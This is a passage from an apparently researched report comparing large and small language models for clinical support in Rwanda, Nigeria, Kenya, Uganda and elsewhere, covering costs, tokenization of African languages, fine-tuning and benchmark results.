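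That low figure also helps the case for small models in one respect. If GPT-4o's benefit is too small to detect among 9,000 patients, a clinic without access to such a model is missing less than the enthusiasm for AI would suggest, at least as far as anyone has measured. A benefit that small also means that no affordable trial is likely to show whether a large model gives patients better results than a mid-sized one. The choice will have to depend on other evidence, such as how often each model misses a dangerous problem or raises a false alarm. Penda could collect this evidence cheaply by using its silent mode to run a smaller model on the same notes in the background and having physicians who had examined the patients compare its alerts with the large model's.

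### Horizon 1000

The Gates Foundation, which paid for the trial, and OpenAI, which paid for the 2025 study, announced their African programme five months before the trial's results appeared. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) describes the $50 million as funding, technology and technical support, but does not give separate figures for cash and services. The programme is meant to help health workers follow complex guidelines and spend less time on paperwork. The announcement does not name AI Consult or any specific model, though Mateen says he is working to bring AI Consult to other health systems.

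Divided equally among the 1,000 clinics, $50 million is $50,000 each. If a clinic saw 50 patients a day for 300 days a year, GPT-4o would cost it about $600 a year at the trial's rate. Most of the money could therefore go to devices, connections, record systems and training, which a clinic starting from paper would need, judging by Penda's experience.

The programme appears to be at an early stage. When Bill Gates visited Rwanda in July 2026, the Kigali newspaper The New Times still described it as a plan and gave no figure for clinics reached. The article, republished by allAfrica as *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026), also lists a separate $7.5 million centre to help Rwanda expand its use of AI.

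In September 2026 the foundation announced a far larger commitment of at least $1 billion over two years for AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. It argues in its annual report that there is little time left to influence who benefits from AI, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). This spending follows a steep fall in aid. Horizon 1000 began about a year after the United States closed its aid agency, USAID (Adegoke, 2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*). The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, told Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, that AI's efficiencies cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

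Horizon 1000 could answer the question the Nairobi trial left open. OpenAI promises to judge the programme by what improves care but hasn't named a measure. If the organisers introduced the tool to clinics in a random order and recorded deaths, hospital admissions and return visits both in clinics that had it and in those still waiting, they could compare the two groups at little extra cost. Spread over 1,000 clinics, Mateen's 139,000 patients would be only 139 per clinic. The organisers would need more than that, because patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other, but the clinics would see that many within weeks.

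## Community health workers' questions in Rwanda: price and language

Community health workers in Rwanda, where Horizon 1000 is to begin, mostly speak Kinyarwanda with their patients, and far less written text exists in Kinyarwanda than in English. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, by Samuel Rutunda, Gwydion Williams and colleagues, compares answers to these workers' questions from five language models and from local clinicians, in both languages, and calculates what each answer cost. The Gates Foundation paid for this study too.

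### From voice recording to score

In December 2024 the researchers trained 101 community health workers from four districts to describe a case in full: the symptoms, the patient's history, what the worker had done and what they wanted to know. Over three weeks the workers recorded 7,143 questions on a phone app. Nurses were told to reject questions that lacked essential information or were hard to hear. They rejected about a fifth, which left 5,609. Of these, 1,133 were about malaria and 802 were about the health of mothers and newborns. Linguists corrected the transcripts and translated the questions into English.

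Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses answered the questions as if they were staffing an advice line. The researchers also put the questions to Gemini 2 Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B, a medical model from the family the Zanzibar project first planned to use. None of the five can run on a phone. Meditron, the only one the researchers hosted themselves, needed two data-centre graphics cards.

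Six senior doctors then scored the answers to a random sample of 524 questions. They gave each answer 1 to 5 points on 11 measures, such as agreement with medical consensus, missing information, likelihood of harm and understanding of local conditions. Two doctors scored each answer separately and discussed any scores that were more than a point apart. The doctors could not agree on 18 questions, so the results cover the other 506, 401 in English and 105 in Kinyarwanda.

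| Source of the answer | Mean score in English |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 4.56 |
| GPT-4o | 4.53 |
| o3-mini | 4.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.16 |
| Meditron-70B | 3.99 |

All five models scored higher than the clinicians on every measure. The general practitioners were 0.83 points behind Gemini on average, which puts them at about 3.7.

### Why a higher score may not mean better care

Answer length explains part of the difference. The clinicians scored about 4.0 for leaving out irrelevant material, but only 3.4 (general practitioners) and 3.3 (nurses) for including everything important. The researchers paid them a fixed sum per answer, which gave them little reason to write longer answers.

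In one example from Rutunda and colleagues, a worker had taken a 52-year-old woman to a quiet place because she became distressed during the commemoration of the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi, and asked what else would help. The clinician replied in under 80 words that the woman might have post-traumatic stress disorder and needed a psychiatrist. Gemini's reply was more than 500 words long and included a breathing exercise, advice to let the woman lead the conversation, places to refer her and a reminder to check whether she had enough to eat. Gemini's answer is more useful here because the clinician suggested nothing the worker could do that day. But a worker with a convulsing child would have to find the one urgent instruction in a reply of that length, and the scores do not measure whether workers can.

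The questions were also easier than real ones. The workers had just had a day's training in asking them, and the nurses had removed incomplete ones. In ordinary use a model would receive some incomplete questions and need to ask for the missing details, but the study allowed only one question and one answer. No patient received any of the advice. In the Kano experiment by Abaluck and colleagues, written plans earned better ratings with little or no improvement in care, so good ratings in Rwanda may not mean better care either.

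The study also does not show that models that beat the clinicians would improve on current care. Rwanda has no national advice line of the kind the study imitated. Its community health workers follow fixed decision steps, on paper or in an app, and the study did not compare the models with those.

### What changes in Kinyarwanda

Four of the models scored an average of 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English, less than a fifth of Gemini's lead over the general practitioners. The doctors scored different questions in the two languages, so some of that difference could be due to chance. Meditron's output was unusable. The paper is inconsistent about DeepSeek R1, reporting Kinyarwanda scores for it but leaving it out of the cost comparison because it supposedly could not work in the language.

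Kinyarwanda may be fairly easy for language models compared with other African languages. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Kinyarwanda, Swahili, Zulu and Amharic as in English, while Yoruba and Wolof were among the weaker languages. Even so, there is little Kinyarwanda text to train on. According to *KinyaMed* (2026), one recent project to adapt models to African languages had 481 million tokens of Kinyarwanda. Some developers now train a model on 20 trillion tokens, about 40,000 times as many.

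The shortage of Kinyarwanda text also raises the price of an answer. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, builds its vocabulary from single characters or bytes. It repeatedly joins the pair that occurs together most often in the training text into a new token, until it has perhaps 200,000 tokens. Common English words end up as single tokens, but most Kinyarwanda words are too rare in the training text for that, partly because the language packs into one word what English spreads over several. Gemini's reply about the distressed woman included "birumvikana" ("it's understandable"), which a tokenizer is likely to cut into several pieces.

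The average answer took 905 tokens in English and 1,173 in Kinyarwanda, 30% more for a similar number of words. It cost $0.0035 in English and $0.0044 in Kinyarwanda. (The paper lists the models' token prices in cents, but the totals only make sense if the prices are in dollars.) Nurses received $3.80 per answer and general practitioners received $5.43, which the researchers think is more than such a service would normally pay.

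Other African languages seem to fare worse. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, compared translations of the same sentences in 20 African languages and found a median premium of 1.88 with GPT-5's tokenizer. Amharic, which has its own script, had a premium of 7.4. The definition is:

premium = tokens per word in the language ÷ tokens per word in English

Somide treats the premium in tokens per word as the extra cost of saying the same thing, which is right only if both languages use the same number of words. Suppose a sentence takes seven words and eight tokens in English, and four long words and 12 tokens in another language. The premium is (12 ÷ 4) ÷ (8 ÷ 7), or about 2.6, but the sentence costs only 1.5 times as much (12 ÷ 8). The premium therefore overstates the extra cost for languages with long words.

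The token penalty is a bigger problem for small models on phones than for cloud models that charge by the token. In the cloud, a 30% surcharge on a third of a cent hardly matters. *The humanitarian AI paradox* (van der Boor and van der Boor, 2026) reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about tenfold a year, and at that rate six weeks of falling prices cancel the surcharge. On a phone, the extra tokens use more time and battery power. The Zanzibar assistant takes 43 seconds per answer in English on a fast tablet, and 30% more tokens throughout would make that about 56 seconds. Less guideline text would also fit within the assistant's limit of 4,096 tokens.

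### One question a day from 60,000 workers

Rutunda and colleagues consider what would happen if each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked a model one question every working day. With 240 working days a year:

60,000 × 240 = 14.4 million questions a year

14.4 million × $0.0044 = about $63,000 a year for the model

The researchers paid doctors $9.17 for each answer they assessed. They calculate that even at a tenth of that rate, checking the answers would cost over $13 million a year, about 200 times as much as producing them.

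| Task, for 14.4 million answers | Cost per answer | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers in English | $0.0035 | $50,000 |
| Model answers in Kinyarwanda | $0.0044 | $63,000 |
| Doctor checks at a tenth of the study's rate | $0.917 | $13.2 million |
| Senior nurse writes the answer | $3.80 | $55 million |
| General practitioner writes the answer | $5.43 | $78 million |
| Doctor checks at the study's full rate | $9.17 | $132 million |

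The model would cost about a dollar per worker per year. Real conversations would take several exchanges, but even at ten times that cost, the total would be well under a million dollars a year. Computing cost therefore does not keep these workers from using AI, at least if they have a phone and a signal. By December 2024, only 1,500 of them had Rwanda's decision-support app on a smartphone.

This weakens the price argument for small models. Replacing the cloud model with a free small model on the workers' phones would save at most $63,000 a year, before any spending on better phones. If the small model gave worse advice and the ministry therefore had doctors check 7,000 more answers a year, or about one in 2,000, the cost of those checks would use up the saving.

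Finding out how often the model is wrong would cost far less than the $13 million estimate, because doctors would only need to check a sample of answers. Checking 1,000 random answers at the full rate would cost about $9,000. If 1% of answers were dangerous, the estimate from a sample of that size would usually be within about 0.6 percentage points of the true rate. The ministry would need a new sample for each language and each new version of the model, but this would still be affordable.

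Catching each dangerous answer before a worker acts on it would be far more expensive, because someone would have to read every answer. At the study's rates, a doctor's check costs more than twice as much as having a nurse write the answer. A quick safety check would be cheaper than scoring 11 measures, but it would still use up most of the time the model was supposed to save. Rutunda and colleagues recommend automatic checking instead, but that requires a trustworthy standard to check against, and some tasks don't have one. *KinyaMed*, which describes a Kinyarwanda system being built to judge how urgently a patient needs care, found no validated method in any language for doing so from the patient's own written words.

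### Small models in Hausa, Swahili and Zulu

The slight drop in Kinyarwanda was in large models. Small models did much worse in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. For *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, in both English and Hausa. In one, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop the six-month treatment. They gave the questions to five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and to a frontier model from Google's Gemini series.

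Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigeria's national guidelines. They gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a partial one, 0 for a wrong or unintelligible one and −1 for a harmful one.

| Model | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five small models | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion), the best of the five in Hausa | 1.83 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 1.83 | −0.33 |
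| Gemini | 2.00 | 1.75 |

Some failures were easy to notice. MedGemma (4 billion) timed out on most of the Hausa questions, and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) answered many of them in Swahili, which is unrelated to Hausa. Fluent but wrong answers are more worrying, because a health worker might follow them. The raters initially called 5% of the small models' English answers and 38% of their Hausa answers harmful. But they disagreed about whether a garbled reply to an emergency counts as harm, and the Hausa figure fell to 25% once they settled on a rule. The second rater also gave the small models an average of 0.18 in Hausa, slightly above zero. The gap between the small models and Gemini is much better established than the rate of harm.

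Twelve questions and five models are too little evidence for Oladimeji and colleagues to blame the whole class of models that can run in poor clinics. All five models are older than Gemma 4, the model in the Zanzibar assistant. Two generations of Gemma of the same size differed twofold in harm there, so a newer small model might do much better in Hausa. Gemma 4's performance in Swahili is also unknown, because the Zanzibar developers withdrew their bilingual prompt without testing it.

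In a larger test, *HealMed* (2026), 14 models answered medical questions in nine languages. Their scores also dropped, averaging 15.4 percentage points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu than in English. The closed commercial models were the most accurate, and their scores fell the least. Gemini sorted texts by topic about as well in Zulu as in English, so a good result on an easy language task in Zulu or Kinyarwanda is a poor guide to how well a model gives medical advice in that language.

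Miranda and colleagues explain that a small model has less capacity for each language, and that each added language leaves less for the others. They also point out that countries with many languages tend to have the lowest internet use. This is a serious problem for the fairness argument, because the places that most need an offline model are often those whose languages small models handle worst.

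There is less evidence for South Asian languages. Oladimeji and colleagues cite IndicSafe, a test in 12 of these languages, which found that the rate of safe responses varied by more than 17 percentage points between them. But such tests mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, so they are weak evidence of whether it would recommend the right treatment for a feverish child.

### How much fine-tuning helps

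The language of the training examples seems to matter more than their subject. Two of the five small models in the Hausa test had extra medical training, but they did no better than general models of similar size, and often worse. The researchers suspect that this training was in English.

Training a model on medical material in the local language helps much more. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a large model to translate medical questions into 20 languages, and medical experts checked samples. The team tested 56 models in 12 of these languages, including Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, and fine-tuned several small models on the same 12.

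| Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma (4 billion parameters) | 42.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 43.8% | 62.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b (about 20 billion) | 67.4% | Not fine-tuned |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the 56 | 77.3% | Not fine-tuned |

Fine-tuning closed about half of the gap between the small models and the best one. A mid-sized model still beat both small models without fine-tuning, which again suggests that running a larger model on a local server would help more than fine-tuning a small one for a phone. The gains from fine-tuning may also be smaller in practice, because the training examples came from the same collection as the test, so the models had practised the kind of question they would face, mostly multiple choice. Yang and colleagues have not tested the fine-tuned models on open questions like those of the Rwandan workers. Their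 collection includes Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, but the test's 12 languages do not include any of these.

In mathematics, training has closed the gap. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that scored 79.2% on a set of Swahili problems, up from 27.2% for its base model. GPT-4o scored 68.0% under the same rules, partly because it lost marks for formatting, and 78.8% in an earlier study that chose the best prompt for each model. The developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The same method would be far more expensive in medicine, because a computer can check a sum for free but a doctor has to judge a treatment plan.

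Adding a few worked examples to the prompt is a cheaper option. *AfrIFact* (2026) tested whether models could check facts, including health facts, in African languages. Adding examples raised the accuracy of one 14-billion-parameter model by up to 43 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 remained well ahead. On a phone, the examples would also make every prompt longer, so users would wait longer for an answer.

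### Speech and translation

Many community health workers would find it easier to speak a question than to type it, and small models can do speech recognition. Miranda and colleagues mention Omnilingual ASR, which covers more than 1,600 languages and comes in a version with 600 million parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, that version would take up about 0.3 GB, small enough for a cheap phone. But a model that covers a language may still transcribe "fifteen" milligrams as "fifty". The Rwandan study does not show how much such mistakes matter, because linguists corrected every transcript before the models received it.

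A phone could also translate the question into English and pass it to a small model that works well in English. The Rwandan researchers' experience suggests translation would be the weak point. They began with a translation tool built by Digital Umuganda, the Rwandan company that made the app, and linguists left only 586 of its 2,784 translations unchanged (21%). They switched to GPT-4o for the remaining 2,825 questions, and the linguists left 2,711 of its translations unchanged (96%). The linguists knew the work better by then and may have become less strict, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

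*The African Languages Lab* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a small model, with 1 billion parameters, raised its translation scores in 31 African languages by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. Swahili and Hausa gained more than 40 points, while Fon and Bambara gained little. An offline assistant for a Fon speaker would therefore start from a poor translation, which a medical model that works only in English could not check against the patient's original words.

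### The field study

In a second Rwandan study, *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) planned to test GPT-4 on real consultations. One hundred community health workers in two districts would record 800 visits. GPT-4 would read each transcript and decide whether to refer the patient, and panels of general practitioners would judge its decision and the worker's. This comparison is fairer than the one with clinicians on an imaginary advice line, because the workers follow the national decision steps as usual.

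Recruitment began in July 2025, and the team expected results by the end of that year, but it does not appear to have published any as of December 2026. PATH's programme page, *Large language models for health equity*, lists only the protocol and a press release for Rwanda. The results will not show how well GPT-4 handles the original language of the recordings, because a translation program turns each one into English before it reaches GPT-4. They also will not show whether patients benefit, because the model's advice is not used in their care.

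## Open models on laptops and hospital servers

An ordinary laptop has more memory than most phones and can run a small model on its main processor, without a graphics card. A computer with one graphics card can run a mid-sized model. In the Zanzibar developers' comparison, the rate of harmful answers roughly halved at that size. Most studies of these two arrangements use exam questions or written cases, so they measure the models' knowledge better than how well the models would work in a clinic.

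### The same question in five wordings

A reliable model should give the same advice to two health workers who describe the same patient in different words. Hariprasad (2026) tested this in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, running five open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on a computer without a graphics card.

The questions came from three collections, 200 from each: MedQA (the US medical licensing exam), MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) and PubMedQA, which asks for a yes, no or maybe answer about a research abstract. Each question had five versions: the original, a formal version, a plain-language version, one with almost no instructions, and one that told the model to answer as a practising physician. The program always chose the most probable token, so a model's answer to a question could change only if the wording changed.

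consistency = number of versions that produced the most common answer ÷ 5

If a model answers A, B, B, B and A, its consistency is 0.6. Its final answer is B, which counts towards its accuracy. The results for the US exam questions, which have four options each, were:

| Model | Parameters | Consistency | Accuracy | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.89 | 40.0% | 2.1% |
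| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.78 | 49.0% | 0.8% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.8 billion | 0.70 | 48.0% | 10.5% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 0.80 | 45.0% | 4.7% |
| Meditron | 7 billion | 0.76 | 30.0% | 22.8% |

Gemma 2 was the most consistent model but less accurate than all the others except Meditron. It chose the same wrong option all five times on 77 of the 200 questions.

A model can be consistently wrong if its training has strongly linked a question to an incorrect answer. Hariprasad gives the example of a model that keeps suggesting a blood clot in the lung for a patient who has pneumonia. If the link between the symptoms and the clot is strong enough, rewording the question won't change the answer. A model may also favour a position in the list, such as the second option, which would produce the same answer every time for reasons unrelated to medicine. Gemma 2 may have picked up such habits from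 the larger model it was trained to imitate, but the test can't show whether it did.

Asking a question again in different words would not have helped a nurse judge whether Gemma 2's answer was right. The model gave five identical answers to 127 questions and was right on 50 of them (39%). On the other 73 questions, where its answers varied, it was right 41% of the time.

Hariprasad also advises developers not to tell a small model to act as a doctor. This instruction cut Phi-3 Mini's accuracy on the US questions to 26.5%, from 48.0% with almost no instructions. But the paper overstates the effect by reporting it in all models and collections. Llama 3.2 did better on the US questions when told to act as a doctor (47.0%) than with the formal wording (44.5%), and it also got its best PubMedQA score with the doctor instruction. Developers would have to test the instruction on the model they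 choose.

The accuracy figures probably understate what a laptop can do now. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and each had only ten tokens for its answer, so it could not write out any reasoning first. With 200 questions per collection, the difference between Llama 3.2 and Mistral could be due to chance.

### Aletheia, a diagnosis aid for East Africa

Aletheia, a diagnostic program that researchers at Soroti University in Uganda described in July 2026, runs on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. A clinical officer enters symptoms, and the program suggests further questions, then recommends tests. Once the officer enters the results, it ranks the likely diagnoses. Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (*Aletheia*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, and stored it at about 4 bits per parameter. The file takes up 1.93 GB, and the program used at most 3.3 GB of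 memory.

Aletheia's three stages take about 46 seconds each, or more than two minutes in total. Each stage took 79 seconds until the developers found that, on a chip with four cores, running four parallel tasks was faster than the usual eight. They write that a clinical officer in Soroti District may see 80 to 120 patients a day and have less than five minutes for each. To save time, Aletheia can store a finished case and offer it again when a patient with the same symptoms, age group and sex arrives.

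The team's 30,000 examples included 18,000 synthetic ones, which a program generated from 50 case templates, one for each disease. The other 12,000 came from the same US and Indian exam collections that Hariprasad used. Writing templates was a reasonable way to start, because real records from East African clinics are hard to obtain and exam questions from richer countries contain little about severe malaria or acute malnutrition.

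Aletheia put the right diagnosis first in eight of ten test cases and among its top three in all ten. With so few cases, the true rate of correct first diagnoses could be anywhere from 49% to 94%. The main problem is that the test cases came from the same templates as the training examples. Each template produced an average of 360 training examples, so the model had been trained on close variants of every test case. A larger test built from the same templates would have the same problem.

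The result shows that a 3-billion-parameter model can learn its developers' descriptions of these diseases and reproduce them on a cheap laptop, but not whether those descriptions match the patients who come to a clinic. The developers based the probabilities in the templates on their own clinical knowledge rather than patient counts. A real mother may leave out the symptom that matters most, and her child may have both malaria and pneumonia, or a disease not among the 50.

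The developers report two weaknesses even on their own templates. Aletheia scored only 20% at recommending tests, partly because reasonable alternatives were marked wrong. Its stated probabilities also differed widely from the share of diagnoses that proved correct. If ten diagnoses are each given a 90% probability and seven are right, the gap is 20 percentage points. Aletheia's average gap was 27.5 points, and it was largest for the most dangerous conditions. The screen therefore shows a ranking with bars instead of percentages.

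Aletheia's most useful idea may be to screen questions with ordinary software before they reach the model. The software refuses requests about drug doses and prescriptions, and it made no mistakes on 21 trial questions. It would prevent errors like the dangerously low dose of penicillin that one of the Zanzibar candidates recommended, and it would still work if the developers replaced the model. But it would also refuse a nurse who is alone with a sick newborn and may need the dose more than the diagnosis.

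Two clinicians on the team are trying Aletheia on real cases, and the developers plan an independent study with at least 500 patients. Two of the developers own a company that intends to sell the program.

### Mid-sized models on one graphics card

In *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support*, Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) at University Health Network, a hospital group in Toronto, compared mid-sized open models with some of the best closed ones. They tested the models on 207 case reports from Eurorad, a European library of radiology cases. Each report gave the patient's history, a written description of the scans and a list of possible diagnoses, from which the model chose one. All the cases appeared in 2025, after the models' training data ended. Each model answered each case three times, and the majority answer counted.

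| Model | Memory at 4 bits | Accuracy | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion parameters) | 5 GB | 76.3% | Not fine-tuned |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 GB | 80.7% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3.5 (27 billion) | 16 GB | 80.2% | Not fine-tuned |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 18 GB | 86.5% | Not fine-tuned |
| Qwen3.5 (35 billion) | 20 GB | 84.1% | 87.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69 GB | 83.1% | Not fine-tuned |
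| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) | 386 GB | 81.6% | Not fine-tuned |
| GPT-5-mini | Closed model | 84.5% | Not fine-tuned |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed model | 89.4% | Not fine-tuned |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed model | 91.8% | Not fine-tuned |

Gemma 4 would fit on one 24 GB graphics card, yet it scored only about three points below GPT-5.1 and five below Gemini. With 207 cases, each score is uncertain by about five points either way, so the order of models with similar scores means little. DeepSeek-R1 needs about 20 times as much memory as Gemma 4 but did no better than the mid-sized models. It is also older, which may partly explain its score, as the Zanzibar developers also found that a model's generation can matter as much as its size.

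The gap between model sizes was wider on treatment questions. On 91 multiple-choice questions about managing eye diseases, gpt-oss-120b scored 74.7%, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4% and GPT-5.1 scored 72.5%.

The radiology test made diagnosis easier than it is in most clinics, because an expert had already described the scans and narrowed the possibilities to a short list. A clinical officer with no scanner has to think of the possibilities first. Any wrong choice from the list counted as plausible, which largely explains why 87% of the models' errors were classed as plausible alternatives, a result the paper describes as reassuring.

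The test also did not show how the models run on a hospital's own hardware. The researchers used cloud companies to run all the open models except the two they fine-tuned, and they calculated the memory figures from the number of parameters.

Two of these models, gpt-oss-20b and the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, might run on a laptop because they are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each token. gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion parameters per token, or 1.8 GB at 4 bits, which is about the size of Aletheia's whole model. A laptop with at least 16 GB of memory could therefore run it at roughly Aletheia's speed of seven tokens per second. But these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and 3,000 tokens of reasoning would take about seven minutes at that speed. A graphics card would make the wait short enough for a clinic to accept.

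### Fine-tuning as a substitute for size

Fine-tuning in the ordinary way takes far more memory than running a model, because the computer has to store several extra numbers for each parameter that it adjusts. For a 4-billion-parameter model the total is about 48 GB. Most hospitals that fine-tune models therefore use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition:

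new weights = original weights + s × A × Bᵀ

Here the original weights form a large table of numbers, A and B are two narrow tables, Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns swapped, and s is a fixed number that sets the strength of the change. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million numbers. If A and B are each 4,096 by 16, they have about 131,000 in total, less than 1% as many. Storing the original weights at 4 bits during training saves more memory. *Effective Data Balancing and Fine-Tuning Techniques for Medical sLLMs in Resource-Constrained Domains* (Yoo, Hyeon and Cho, 2026) used both methods on the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's medical model MedGemma and reduced the memory it needed from 48 GB to 20 GB. Walusimbi and colleagues trained Aletheia in under two hours on one data-centre graphics card.

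Munim and colleagues fine-tuned their two models on 1,895 older cases from the Eurorad library. For each case, a larger model from the same family generated the reasoning that led to the known diagnosis, and the smaller model was trained on this reasoning. Fine-tuning improved gpt-oss-20b by 5.8 points and Qwen3.5 by 3.8 points, which brought Qwen3.5 within three cases of GPT-5.1.

Some of the improvement in gpt-oss-20b probably came from extra computing. After fine-tuning, it generated 13 lines of reasoning for each case and took a majority vote, while the original model answered only three times. Qwen3.5, which was fine-tuned without this extra computing, solved 13 cases that its original version had missed, though it must also have missed a few that the original got right. The two cases that only the fine-tuned model solved involved rare diseases, and similar cases were in the training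 set. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have added knowledge of particular diseases more than it improved reasoning. That would still be useful to a ministry whose clinics see the same 50 conditions every week, if it has real records of them.

Choosing a newer model can work as well as fine-tuning an older one. Google's Gemma 4 scored 86.5% without further fine-tuning, the same score as gpt-oss-20b after fine-tuning. A programme that spends a year collecting training cases may then find that a free new model does just as well.

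Medical training can also make a model worse. Meditron, the 7-billion-parameter medical model in Hariprasad's test, was trained on medical papers and guidelines but not to follow instructions. It gave no usable answer to 99% of the PubMedQA prompts, which required only a yes, no or maybe. The language of the training data matters too. When Yoo and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on ten parts English to three parts Korean, its score on Korean medical law fell by 1.2 points and its English score rose by 1.5. These changes are small, but they fit the earlier Hausa results, in which models with extra medical training did no better than general ones.

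### Real records in a Swiss hospital

The least favourable results for small models come from Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland, one of the world's richest countries. Xu and Pythoud, in *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026), call the hospital a "resource-constrained setting" because data protection rules kept patients' records off outside services and the researchers had only three older graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each. The hospital still has far more computing power than a rural dispensary, as well as its own data scientists.

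The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on French records, without worked examples, retrieval or fine-tuning.

| Task | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find a planted fact in a letter | 500 discharge letters | Best model scored 99.8% |
| Find names, dates, addresses and other identifiers | 3,687 documents | Best models scored 0.34 out of 1 |
| Find side effects of cancer immunotherapy | 400 discharge letters | Best model scored 0.35 out of 1 |
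| Translate letters into English | 20 letters | Clinicians satisfied with three of the six models |
| Suggest diagnoses and treatment | 10 neurology cases | Clinicians satisfied with none |

Two sentences in different parts of the letter together gave the planted fact, that a dinosaur called Jackson is purple. Most of the models could answer a question about the dinosaur's colour, so small models may be good enough for finding a test result in a long record. They did badly when they had to judge what the text meant. In the neurology cases, three clinicians rated answers written from patients' notes and test results, and no model reached "satisfied" on any measure, including accuracy and safety. The 24-billion-parameter model was hardly better than those with 8 billion.

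Medical fine-tuning did not help here either. Phi4, a general model with 14 billion parameters, added invented information to two of the 20 translations, while a medical version of it did so in 11. Another medical model answered "John Doe" every time it was asked to find patients' names.

Xu and Pythoud conclude that such models are not ready for clinical decisions. Ten cases are enough to support that conclusion if every model makes serious mistakes in them. But the study is not evidence that a larger model would have done better, because the researchers did not test one on the same records. They cite GPT-4's good results on other diagnostic tests for contrast, but those tests used easier material.

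The hospital could also have run larger models by compressing them. Its old graphics cards cannot handle the number format in which developers release many models, so the software converted the weights to 32 bits, or four bytes per parameter. At that size, a 24-billion-parameter model takes 96 GB, more than all three cards hold, so part of it had to go into slower memory. Compressed to 4 bits, the same model would fit on one card, and a 70-billion-parameter model on two. The researchers excluded compressed models to keep the comparison simple, so their results reflect that choice as well as the shortage of hardware.

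These results differ greatly from Toronto's, but the two studies have little in common. The Toronto study used newer models, which chose from a list after an expert had prepared the case. In Lausanne, the models had to write an assessment from untidy notes in French. A health ministry should expect results closer to Lausanne's, at least until someone tests the newer models on real records.

### Four-bit models in Brazil

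Evidence beyond the Zanzibar tests also supports compressing models. *Breaking the Cost Barrier* (Ventura D’addario, 2025) compared Google's Gemma 3 models at full precision and at 4 bits on HealthQA-BR, a set of questions about Brazilian health care. At 4 bits, the 12-billion-parameter model lost 1.3 percentage points of accuracy but needed 69% less computing resource to answer questions and 80% less to fine-tune. The 69% saving is close to the 75% by which 4-bit storage shrinks the weights.

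The loss was also small in Portuguese, which is useful to know because the Zanzibar developers had tested only English questions. However, Portuguese is far more common in training data than Swahili or Hausa. Brazil is also much richer than Kenya or Rwanda. Its ministry of health, which helped pay for the study along with the Gates Foundation, can support specialists whom a poorer ministry may not have.

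### MedGemma and DeepSeek against Kenyan clinicians

The most relevant comparison of open and closed models is *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), for which 145 nurses in three Kenyan counties described patients like those they see and asked what to do. The researchers put 507 of these vignettes to two open-weight models, MedGemma and DeepSeek-R1, and three closed ones, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3. Fifty-one Kenyan doctors, more than half of them with less than a year's experience, answered by hand. Six family physicians then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 measures without being told who or what had written them.

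| Measure | Doctors | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25 | 4.72 |
| Expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25 | 4.73 |
| No important omissions | 2.58 | 4.16 | 4.68 |
| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29 | 4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54 | 4.81 |
| No irrelevant material | 4.28 | 4.25 | 4.35 |

The model o3 scored highest on most measures. The article does not list MedGemma's scores separately, but the lowest score on each of these measures was at most about half a point below the highest, so MedGemma was no further behind than that. The statistical analysis found no clear difference between most of the models.

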